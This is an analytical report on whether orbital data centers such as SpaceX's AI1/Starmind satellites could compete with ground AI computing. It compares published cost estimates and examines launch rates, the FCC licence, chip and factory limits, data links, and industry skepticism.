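Published estimates range from orbit being cheaper than the ground to orbit costing more than three times as much, partly because they count different things. Forethought compares the full cost of a gigawatt over five years, including chips. Turyshev compares the price of building and launching satellites with the price of ground infrastructure. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) covers the price of launch and how well the satellites would work together. Google's Project Suncatcher study, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), includes a forecast of launch prices. TechTarget (2026) reports the July results of the public calculator run by Andrew McCalip, head of research and development at the space manufacturing company Varda.

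| Estimate | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Everything, over five years | Break-even near $100 per kilogram |
| Turyshev | Launch and satellite, without chips, at 40 kg per kilowatt | Both together must cost $250–1,000 per kilogram |
| van Berkel | Launch only, at 10 kg per kilowatt | $2 billion per gigawatt at $200 per kilogram |
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | Future launch price | $200 per kilogram or less by the mid-2030s |
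| McCalip, July settings | One gigawatt for five years, apparently without chips | $51.1 billion in orbit, $15.9 billion on the ground |
| McCalip, optimistic settings | The same | $16.7 billion in orbit at $500 per kilogram, $12.1 billion at $200 |

In McCalip's calculator, orbit comes out cheaper or more expensive than the ground depending on the settings. The optimistic settings, from *Crunching the numbers*, assume 70 watts per kilogram, which is SpaceX's figure for AI1, and $5 per watt for the satellite. Orbit then breaks even at a launch price of about $450 per kilogram, twice the break-even price in the worked example. Most of that difference is because McCalip's ground facility costs $15.9 billion over five years, while the one in the example costs about $12 billion. Even the most favorable result saves only $3.8 billion, which is about 8 percent of the total cost on the ground once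 $30 billion of chips is added to both sides.

Forethought is less favorable to orbit than the worked example. It assumes $25.6 billion of computer hardware per gigawatt in every case and gets these totals for five years:

| Scenario | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| Ground, grid power | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| Ground, off-grid with full battery backup | $42.5 billion |
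| Orbit, $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion |

Weight probably explains much of the difference. The Starlink-type solar array in Forethought's power calculations weighs 17.6 kilograms per kilowatt of steady supply, which is more per kilowatt than a complete AI1 by SpaceX's figures. Forethought also adds 38 percent for failed chips, compared with 25 percent in the worked example. But its two cheaper orbital scenarios assume engineers make the servers lighter. The cheaper of the two costs 18 percent less than the cheapest ground scenario.

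Forethought also gives a higher break-even launch price of $250 per kilogram for the power supply alone. The ground system costs $5,590 and the solar panels in orbit cost $1,198, so the difference would pay to launch 17.6 kilograms at that price. However, this counts the full cost of the ground system against five years of use, although its panels and turbine would last much longer. Applying Epoch AI's two factors lowers the break-even price to about $100 per kilogram. The comparison of complete data centers avoids this problem by spreading the cost of ground infrastructure over 20 years.

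Turyshev puts the test as an inequality:

(launch price + build price per kilogram) × weight per kilowatt ≤ ground infrastructure price per kilowatt

Turyshev's paper, dated 1 May 2026, uses ground prices of $10 to $40 per watt. To match those prices with a satellite weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt, an operator could spend $250 to $1,000 per kilogram on launch and construction together. The list price of a dedicated Falcon 9 launch alone is about $3,400 per kilogram. Epoch AI's ground price of $14 per watt, near the bottom of Turyshev's range, allows only $350 per kilogram at the same weight. If AI1 really weighs 14 kilograms per kilowatt, it allows $1,000. The upper half of Turyshev's price range therefore looks generous to orbit, but the paper's weight assumption is much less favorable to orbit than SpaceX's figure.

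This test compares purchase prices, so it does not include electricity or the longer life of a building. Turyshev handles satellite losses separately. If 10 percent of satellites fail each year, computing costs 27 percent more over a five-year mission, and if 20 percent fail, 58 percent more. With 10 percent failures, the increase rises to 93 percent when the paper also counts the value the satellites' computers lose as newer chips on the ground do more per watt. The 93 percent figure probably overstates orbit's disadvantage, since a ground operator that keeps its servers for five years has aging chips too. Chips in orbit lose more value than those on the ground mainly because months pass between making a satellite and switching it on.

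van Berkel takes Musk's planning weight of 10 kilograms per kilowatt and calls the resulting $2 billion launch bill modest beside a ground data center costing $35 billion to $60 billion. This leaves out the price of the satellites' panels, radiators and structure. It also assigns only $12 billion to $20 billion of the ground cost to computing hardware, well below Epoch AI's $30 billion, which makes the part that orbit could replace look larger.

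The paper is more useful on the difference between inference and training. Van Berkel considers 8,000 satellites training a model with a trillion parameters. Each satellite works on different data, and after every step they must share and average their corrections to the model. On the ground, a network connecting 8,000 racks could carry 28,800 terabytes a second between its two halves. The satellites' laser links could carry at most 10, so their chips would spend most of their time waiting. As a rough estimate, training in orbit would cost at least 100 times as much as on the ground, though lasers about 100 times faster would close much of the gap. Inference on a single satellite avoids this communication delay, so the argument for cheaper computing in orbit applies to inference, not training.

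Google's forecast comes from a learning curve, which assumes prices fall by a steady percentage each time total output doubles. Michigan Public reports that Google thinks orbital data centers will begin to make sense at $200 per kilogram. At that price, launching one kilowatt of AI1 costs about $670 a year, close to the $590 electricity bill on the ground, but the $670 does not cover the satellite itself. *The $200/kg Threshold* (Harper, 2026) similarly concludes that above roughly $200 per kilogram, launch costs alone would rule out orbital data centers. Harper's reference design weighs 41.4 kilograms per kilowatt, so launching it at $200 per kilogram would cost about $8.30 per watt, leaving only $5.70 of Epoch AI's $14 per watt for the satellite.

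### Will orbit be the cheapest place by early 2029?

In February 2026, Musk forecast that orbit would be the cheapest place for AI within 30 to 36 months, or by February 2029 at the latest. In March he said it "may be only two or three years", according to IBM.

SpaceX will launch its own satellites, so it does not have to wait for the market price of launch to fall. It bears only its own cost, plus any profit it gives up by not selling the rocket's space to someone else. Philip Johnston of Starcloud expects Starship to bring prices down to between $100 and $200 per kilogram, while SpaceX's cost could be as low as $20, according to *Crunching the numbers*. Forethought puts the cost at about $228 if SpaceX reuses only the booster for ten flights, and at $93 if both stages fly ten times.

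If AI1 meets its weight target and costs $5 per watt to build, it could come close to break-even before SpaceX learns to reuse Starship's upper stage. If it weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt, it would fall just short of break-even against grid power even with ten flights of both stages. Musk's forecast therefore depends as much on the satellite as on the rocket, and AI1's weight and price have not been proved in orbit or in a factory.

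Forethought suggests reading Musk's forecast as three to five years, which from May 2026 means 2029 to 2031. Google forecasts launch prices of about $200 per kilogram in the mid-2030s, though SpaceX's internal cost could reach that level sooner than the price it charges customers. Early 2029 is possible but unlikely, because SpaceX would have to come close to its best case on weight, satellite price and launch cost within months of the first deployments. The early 2030s are more plausible for inference. The saving would probably be modest at first, because the chips would still cost the same.

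### What if nobody can get power on the ground?

A company that cannot get power on Earth at any price will compare orbit with leaving its computers unbuilt or switched off, not with the cost of grid power. This is the best answer to the cost studies, and it fits Musk's argument to Patel that owners will have chips they cannot turn on.

Delaying a data center costs money. Cleanview estimates AI revenue at $10,000 to $12,000 a year per kilowatt. Epoch AI's model puts the cost of a ground data center at $8,500 a year per kilowatt, which leaves a profit of $1,500 to $3,500. A company that postpones a whole project by a year, including buying the chips, loses that profit. A company that already has chips in a warehouse loses much more, but it can usually rent or sell them to someone with power. It can't just send them to orbit instead, because ordinary server racks are not ready to launch.

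At $1,500 per kilogram, computing on AI1 would cost about $13,900 a year per kilowatt, including the chips. That is more than the revenue, so computing in orbit would lose money even if no more power were available on Earth. A severe shortage could change this by raising the price of computing. Revenue would have to rise by 16 to 39 percent for computing in orbit to break even, or more than double if the satellite weighed 40 kilograms per kilowatt.

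The argument becomes much stronger as launch gets cheaper. At $500 per kilogram, AI1 would cost about $9,700 a year and make a small profit. Over five years, it would cost about $6,000 more per kilowatt than a ground data center on grid power. A ground builder would lose the same amount from a delay of 1.7 to 4 years, and Forethought says grid queues stretch to five years in many US regions. If a builder had no option on the ground, orbit would pay at any launch price below about $570 to $1,050 per kilogram, compared with $220 when grid power is available.

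Most builders still have other options. At a launch price of $1,500, AI1 would be cheaper only if ground electricity cost more than about 84 cents per kilowatt-hour, ten times Epoch AI's grid price. At $500, the threshold would be 25 cents. By the same method, solar costs about 37 cents with several days of batteries and about 10 cents with gas backup, so at a launch price of $500 AI1 would be cheaper than the first but not the second. On-site power can also be quick. Forethought notes that xAI brought its Memphis site online in 122 days.

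Delay looks far more expensive when judged by SpaceX's own returns. Johnsen said in August that new computing was earning back its cost in less than a year. At $44 per watt, that would mean revenue of at least $44,000 a year per kilowatt, about four times Cleanview's estimate. Avoiding a nine-month delay would then justify AI1 even at a launch cost of $1,500 per kilogram. Such returns are unlikely to last once competitors add more computing. While they do last, SpaceX can afford even the most expensive power on the ground, so high revenue favors orbit only if SpaceX can launch satellites sooner than anyone can build a power plant.

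Nishball and colleagues similarly argue that orbital data centers make sense if AI demand far exceeds every layer of power supply on the ground, starting with the grid, and that launch, solar arrays and radiators must also become much cheaper. The shortage would have to extend beyond the places where builders now meet resistance. A reader who replied to Forethought noted that many parts of the world have few local opponents, or have regulators who care more about a developer's money. A company shut out of one country can weigh orbit against a site in another, which would have no launch costs.

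## Could orbit relieve the shortage in time, and what would limit it there?

Computing in orbit will probably come too late to relieve the power shortage of the late 2020s. SpaceX hopes to launch its first AI1 satellites in the third quarter of 2027, but a gigawatt would take about 6,000 of them and at least 143 Starship flights. If SpaceX launches them as fast as it has launched Starlink satellites, the first gigawatt will be in orbit between late 2029 and late 2031. By then, builders on the ground should have shorter waits for grid studies and perhaps for gas turbines. Rockets, factories and chips would limit computing in orbit.

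### SpaceX's launch dates

SpaceX first aimed to fly prototypes in early 2027. In August 2026, Musk expected the first data centers to reach orbit in the fourth quarter of 2027 and significant scale in 2028, according to *SpaceX tror på datasentre i bane i 2028*, from the Norwegian technology site Digi.no. Ehsan (2026) noted in *Musk Says Nvidia Data Centers Hit Orbit in 2027* that SpaceX had given investors a later date only three months earlier. In November, Musk moved the first launch up to the third quarter of 2027 but spoke of massive scale by 2029, according to Liang (2026) in *Musk targets 3Q27 launch for Nvidia-powered space data centers*.

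| Stated in 2026 | By | First launch | Large scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | SpaceX prospectus | 2028 at the earliest | – |
| August | Musk | Fourth quarter of 2027 | 2028 |
| September | Bret Johnsen, finance chief | 2027 | Expansion from 2028 |
| November | Musk | Third quarter of 2027 | 2029 |

The decision to use Nvidia's computers may explain why the first launch moved up from 2028 to 2027, since adapting an existing rack is quicker than designing a new computer. The dates for large-scale deployment are harder to judge because none is tied to a figure in gigawatts. Musk also has a poor record of predicting launch dates. In September 2019 he said Starship would reach orbit within six months, but its first full test flight came in April 2023.

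The date of the first launch matters little for the shortage, because one AI1 satellite adds only about 160 kilowatts. A gigawatt takes 6,250 satellites at that power, or 5,700 at 175 kilowatts. SpaceX launched its first batch of Starlink satellites in May 2019 and its 10,000th in March 2026, Griessel reports. That averages about 1,470 a year. At that pace, launching 6,250 AI1 satellites from the third quarter of 2027 would take until late 2031. At SpaceX's 2025 pace of roughly 3,000 Starlink satellites a year, it would take until late 2029. AI1 is heavier than a Starlink satellite, but Starship can carry much more than the Falcon 9 rockets that launched Starlink.

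SpaceX alone plans to have 13 gigawatts on the ground by the end of 2027. If the Berkeley forecast is right, US data centers will add about 9 gigawatts of average demand a year. That would add up to more than 25 gigawatts between the end of 2026 and the earliest likely date for the first gigawatt in orbit. Faster grid studies could help builders from 2028, and Musk says turbines are sold out only through 2030. Orbit could help with a later shortage if demand keeps growing faster than builders on the ground can add power.

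### What the FCC approved

On 25 November 2026, the FCC's Space Bureau authorized up to a million Starmind satellites in order DA 26-1273. The order's wording is "granted-in-part/deferred-in-part — with conditions", according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026), though many headlines presented it as approval of the whole plan.

SpaceX is allowed to use six altitude bands between 500 and 1,002 kilometers, although it had asked to go as high as 2,000. Riley (2026), in *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers*, reports that the bureau accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only below 600 kilometers, and four of the six bands are higher than that. SpaceX must submit a final debris plan and apply for a modification before launching into those four. It plans to fly AI1 at about 600 kilometers, so a small difference in altitude could determine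 whether the first satellites need another approval.

The bureau also postponed a decision on how SpaceX may retire some of the higher satellites, saying it lacked the information to decide. SpaceX wants to move them into disposal orbits around Earth or the Sun instead of letting them burn up in the atmosphere within five years. If each satellite lasts five years, SpaceX would retire 200,000 a year from a full constellation, or about 550 a day. At AI1's original weight of about 2.1 tons, that comes to 420,000 tons a year, many times the mass of the meteoroids that burn up naturally. Scientists do not yet know how much that would affect the upper atmosphere.

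The license covers only a backup radio system for controlling the satellites. The FCC's February notice on the application listed downlink frequencies from 18.3 to 19.3 gigahertz, but the order grants only the upper half. SpaceX must also stop transmitting if it causes harmful interference, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. These restrictions should not limit computing, because the satellites will send their results by laser.

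SpaceX has to meet four deadlines, and Riley reports that missing any of them would void the license.

| Deadline | Satellites in operation | Average computing at 160 kW each |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | 160 kW |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 16 GW |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 80 GW |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 160 GW |

SpaceX's early deadlines are generous. FCC rules normally give the operator of a large constellation six years to launch half of its satellites and nine years to launch them all, but SpaceX has seven years to get one satellite working. The last deadline is much harder to meet. Because each satellite would last five years, nearly all of those operating in November 2040 would have to be launched after November 2035. SpaceX would need to launch an average of 200,000 satellites, with 32 gigawatts of computing, each year.

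The bureau rejected petitions from the American Astronomical Society, Amazon's satellite business and the satellite operator Viasat. Amazon had called the application "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan". The bureau found that no FCC rule limits the size of a constellation, and that the satellites' infrared brightness is not a matter for a radio license. Opponents can still ask the full commission to review the bureau's decision, and can then go to court.

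*SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (David, 2026) quotes the FCC as saying that its approval will let SpaceX "pioneer emergent technology". That is a reason to let the company try, but it is little evidence that the plan will work. The approval does mean that SpaceX probably won't be waiting for the FCC when its first satellites are ready.

### How many Starship flights make a gigawatt?

SpaceX says AI1 provides 70 kilowatts of computing per ton. If Starship carries 100 tons, one flight delivers 7 megawatts, and a gigawatt takes 143 flights. SpaceX launched its Falcon rockets about 165 times in 2025, more launches than any other company or country made. The number of flights needed rises in proportion to the satellite's weight per kilowatt.

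| Weight per kilowatt | Flights for 1 GW | Flights per hour for 100 GW a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kg (Musk's figure in February) | 100 | 1.1 |
| 14 kg (AI1, according to SpaceX) | 143 | 1.6 |
| 34 kg (Turyshev's low estimate) | 340 | 3.9 |
| 59 kg (Turyshev's high estimate) | 590 | 6.7 |

All of these figures may be too low, because reaching a dawn-dusk orbit takes more fuel than reaching an ordinary low orbit. A rocket flying east from Texas gains about 420 meters per second from Earth's rotation. A dawn-dusk orbit runs nearly over the poles and slightly against the rotation, so the rocket loses that speed and has to make up a little more. If Starship's empty upper stage and landing fuel weigh 150 tons, the payload falls from 100 tons to about 70 under the rocket equation (the standard formula relating fuel to speed). A gigawatt of AI1 satellites would then take about 200 flights.

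In his February statement on the xAI takeover, Musk proposed launching a million tons of satellites a year. At 100 tons per flight, that would take 10,000 flights a year, or one every 53 minutes. The statement assumed a later Starship that carries 200 tons, which would reduce the rate to one flight about every 105 minutes. Musk expected a million tons to provide 100 gigawatts, but at AI1's 70 kilowatts per ton it would provide 70 gigawatts.

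Fuel would not prevent this. Each Starship flight burns about 1,100 tons of methane, so 10,000 flights would use around 1.5 percent of annual US natural gas production. An efficient gas plant could run 7 megawatts of computers for about eight weeks on one flight's methane, while the satellites should run for five years.

Launch sites are a tighter limit. By early 2026, US agencies had completed environmental reviews that allow up to 25 Starship launches a year from Texas and 120 from two sites in Florida. If all 145 flights carried a full 100 tons of AI1 satellites, SpaceX could launch about 1 gigawatt a year. To reach 10,000 flights, it would need permission for nearly 70 times as many, and people living near the launch sites would have to accept the noise of every launch. Musk's plan for orbit therefore also depends on permits, which he says hold back data centers on the ground. SpaceX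 could launch from platforms at sea, but it would have to build them and supply them with fuel.

### Starship's record

SpaceX designed both stages of Starship to land and fly again. Starship flew 11 tests between April 2023 and October 2025. SpaceX caught the booster, which is the lower stage, at the launch tower three times and reused a booster twice. Five upper stages made a controlled descent to the ocean, and the other six were lost. In the last two tests the upper stage released dummy satellites, but none of the flights completed an orbit, and SpaceX did not reuse an upper stage.

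That record supports part of the plan. The 70-meter booster is the larger stage to catch and fly again, and SpaceX did both within two and a half years of the first test. But the upper stage comes back from orbital speed, so it gets much hotter, and its heat shield has to survive without needing long repairs. The Space Shuttle also returned from orbit and flew again, but ground crews usually needed months to prepare it for the next flight.

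Turnaround time determines how many upper stages SpaceX needs. Musk told Patel that 20 or 30 might be enough for 10,000 launches a year. SpaceX would need 34 if each could fly every 30 hours, and more than 800 if each took a month to prepare. If it could not reuse them, it would have to build 27 a day.

Launch reliability matters more than usual because the cargo is so expensive. At Epoch AI's price of $30 per watt for computer hardware, plus $5 for the rest of the satellite, a 7-megawatt cargo is worth $245 million. If one flight in ten failed, SpaceX would have to buy 11 percent more satellites and computers. That would add $3.9 billion per gigawatt, more than the $2.9 billion it would cost to launch that gigawatt at $200 per kilogram. At a failure rate of 1 percent, the loss would be about $350 million, which the project could afford.

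Starmind will also have to share Starship with other projects. SpaceX plans to use it to launch the next generation of Starlink satellites, according to isstracker.pl's *FCC approves 7,500 additional Starlink satellites*. NASA has hired the company to land astronauts on the Moon, and each landing will require many tanker flights to refuel the lander in orbit.

### Would chips become the bottleneck?

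Musk expects chips to replace electricity as the main limit on AI in 2029 or 2030. At 72 GPUs per satellite, the first gigawatt in orbit would need about 450,000 GPUs, and 100 gigawatts a year would need 45 million. By Patel's estimate, 100 gigawatts was at least four times all the AI computing in the world in February 2026.

Chip production is hard to expand quickly. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes Nvidia's leading chips, announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and it sells about 50 of them a year. Musk plans to address the shortage with a factory called Terafab, but it will need the same machines.

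A chip shortage would weaken the case for orbit. If chips were scarce and power were not, chip owners would want to start using them immediately and keep them working as long as possible. Chips sent to orbit would sit idle between leaving the factory and starting work, and nobody could repair them there.

Orbit therefore makes most sense when chips are plentiful and power on the ground is scarce. Musk predicted this for late 2026, but the industry was short of both chips and power. It could still happen in the 2030s if Terafab and its competitors succeed while turbines and transmission lines remain hard to get.

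### Factories for satellites and solar cells

Griessel reports that SpaceX plans to build the satellites at a new factory called Gigasat in Bastrop, Texas. For the first gigawatt, Gigasat would have to make about twice as many satellites as SpaceX launched in 2025. That looks achievable over two or three years, since SpaceX already builds satellites on an assembly line.

To launch 100 gigawatts a year, Gigasat would have to complete about 1,700 satellites a day. Tesla made about 1.65 million cars in 2025, or 4,500 a day, and a car weighs about as much as an AI1 satellite. So a large manufacturer could handle the volume, but no one has built spacecraft at anything close to that pace. Each satellite's pumps, lasers, folding wings and radiator must also work for five years without repairs, so a fault that a carmaker would fix with a recall could disable thousands of satellites.

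The supply of solar cells is less of a problem. An AI1 satellite with an average of 160 kilowatts of computing has an array of more than 250 kilowatts. At that ratio, 100 gigawatts of computing would need at least 156 gigawatts of arrays, measured by their output in orbit. Because sunlight is stronger there, the same arrays would be rated at about 115 to 125 gigawatts on the ground. SpaceX and Tesla hope to make 100 gigawatts of cells a year, which is most of that amount, and Chinese factories can already make far more. Mounting the cells on wings light enough to launch is harder.

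### Data links

Inference needs very little communication. Suppose an AI1 satellite could produce a million tokens a second, which would be fast even for a 72-GPU rack. A token is about three-quarters of a word, so the satellite would send 4.5 megabytes of text a second, or 36 megabits. A laser link between Starlink satellites can carry up to 200 gigabits a second, more than 5,000 times as much.

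The connection to the ground has ample capacity too. A million AI1 satellites, each producing a million tokens a second, would send about 36 terabits a second, which 36 next-generation Starlink satellites could carry at a terabit a second each. In practice, SpaceX would need many more, because users are spread around the world and some will want images and video, but Starlink will have thousands. Distance adds little delay, since even a signal relayed halfway around the world takes about 70 milliseconds.

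A large model also fits inside one satellite. The 72 Rubin GPUs together have about 20 terabytes of fast memory, and a model with a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) needs about 1 terabyte at one byte per parameter. Neighboring satellites can therefore fail or fly out of range without affecting the model's answer.

Training is much harder, because after each step the satellites must share about 2 terabytes of corrections to a trillion-parameter model. The links inside one Rubin rack can move 260 terabytes a second, so they would take less than a hundredth of a second. A 200-gigabit-per-second laser link would take 80 seconds, and the largest training runs repeat the exchange many thousands of times.

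Engineers have two ways to reduce the delay. Google's Suncatcher design puts 81 satellites within about a kilometer of one another, so short, powerful laser links can carry much more data. AI1 satellites would be harder to fly that close together because each is more than 70 meters wide. Researchers have trained smaller models with methods that share corrections only once every few hundred steps. If those methods work for the largest models, training in orbit could become practical. SpaceX doesn't need either solution soon, since it expects to use only about a tenth of its computing to train Grok.

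### Altman's and Huang's doubts

According to Griessel, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disputes that Starmind could provide a meaningful amount of AI computing. In February 2026, Altman called data centers in space "ridiculous" under current conditions, citing launch costs and the difficulty of repairing a broken GPU. He accepted that they might make sense one day but said they would not matter at scale this decade.

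Musk has mostly responded to objections about cooling, while Altman's objection is about scale. In March Musk called the debate over radiators "bizarre" and said that SpaceX, with 10,000 satellites in orbit, knows how to get rid of heat in space. That experience is relevant, although AI1 must shed many times as much heat as a Starlink satellite. To answer Altman, Musk has to rely on his forecasts for Starship and his claim that Starmind will reach very large volume in 2029.

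Altman has an interest in the answer, since OpenAI competes with SpaceX's AI business and relies on data centers on the ground. But the number of launches required supports his view on timing. Five gigawatts in orbit by the end of 2030 would equal about 7 percent of the average power US data centers would use that year under the Berkeley forecast, a share most people would call meaningful. To reach it, SpaceX would need more than 700 successful Starship flights in a little over three years, or about four a week from the first launch.

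Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was also skeptical at first. When Musk described solar-powered AI satellites at an investment forum in November 2025, Huang replied, "That's the dream." In February 2026 he said the economics of data centers in space were poor but would improve. Six months later, Nvidia became the sole supplier of AI1's computers. By December it had named the satellite version Kyber Galaxy and shrunk its 72 GPUs and 36 processors to a third of their normal size, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth*.

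Nvidia's work makes a launch in 2027 more believable, because SpaceX no longer has to develop the computer alone. It is weaker evidence that computing in orbit will be cheaper, because Nvidia gets paid for its chips wherever they run. Musk also wants to install the simplified rack on the ground, so Nvidia could recover some of its development costs even if few satellites fly.
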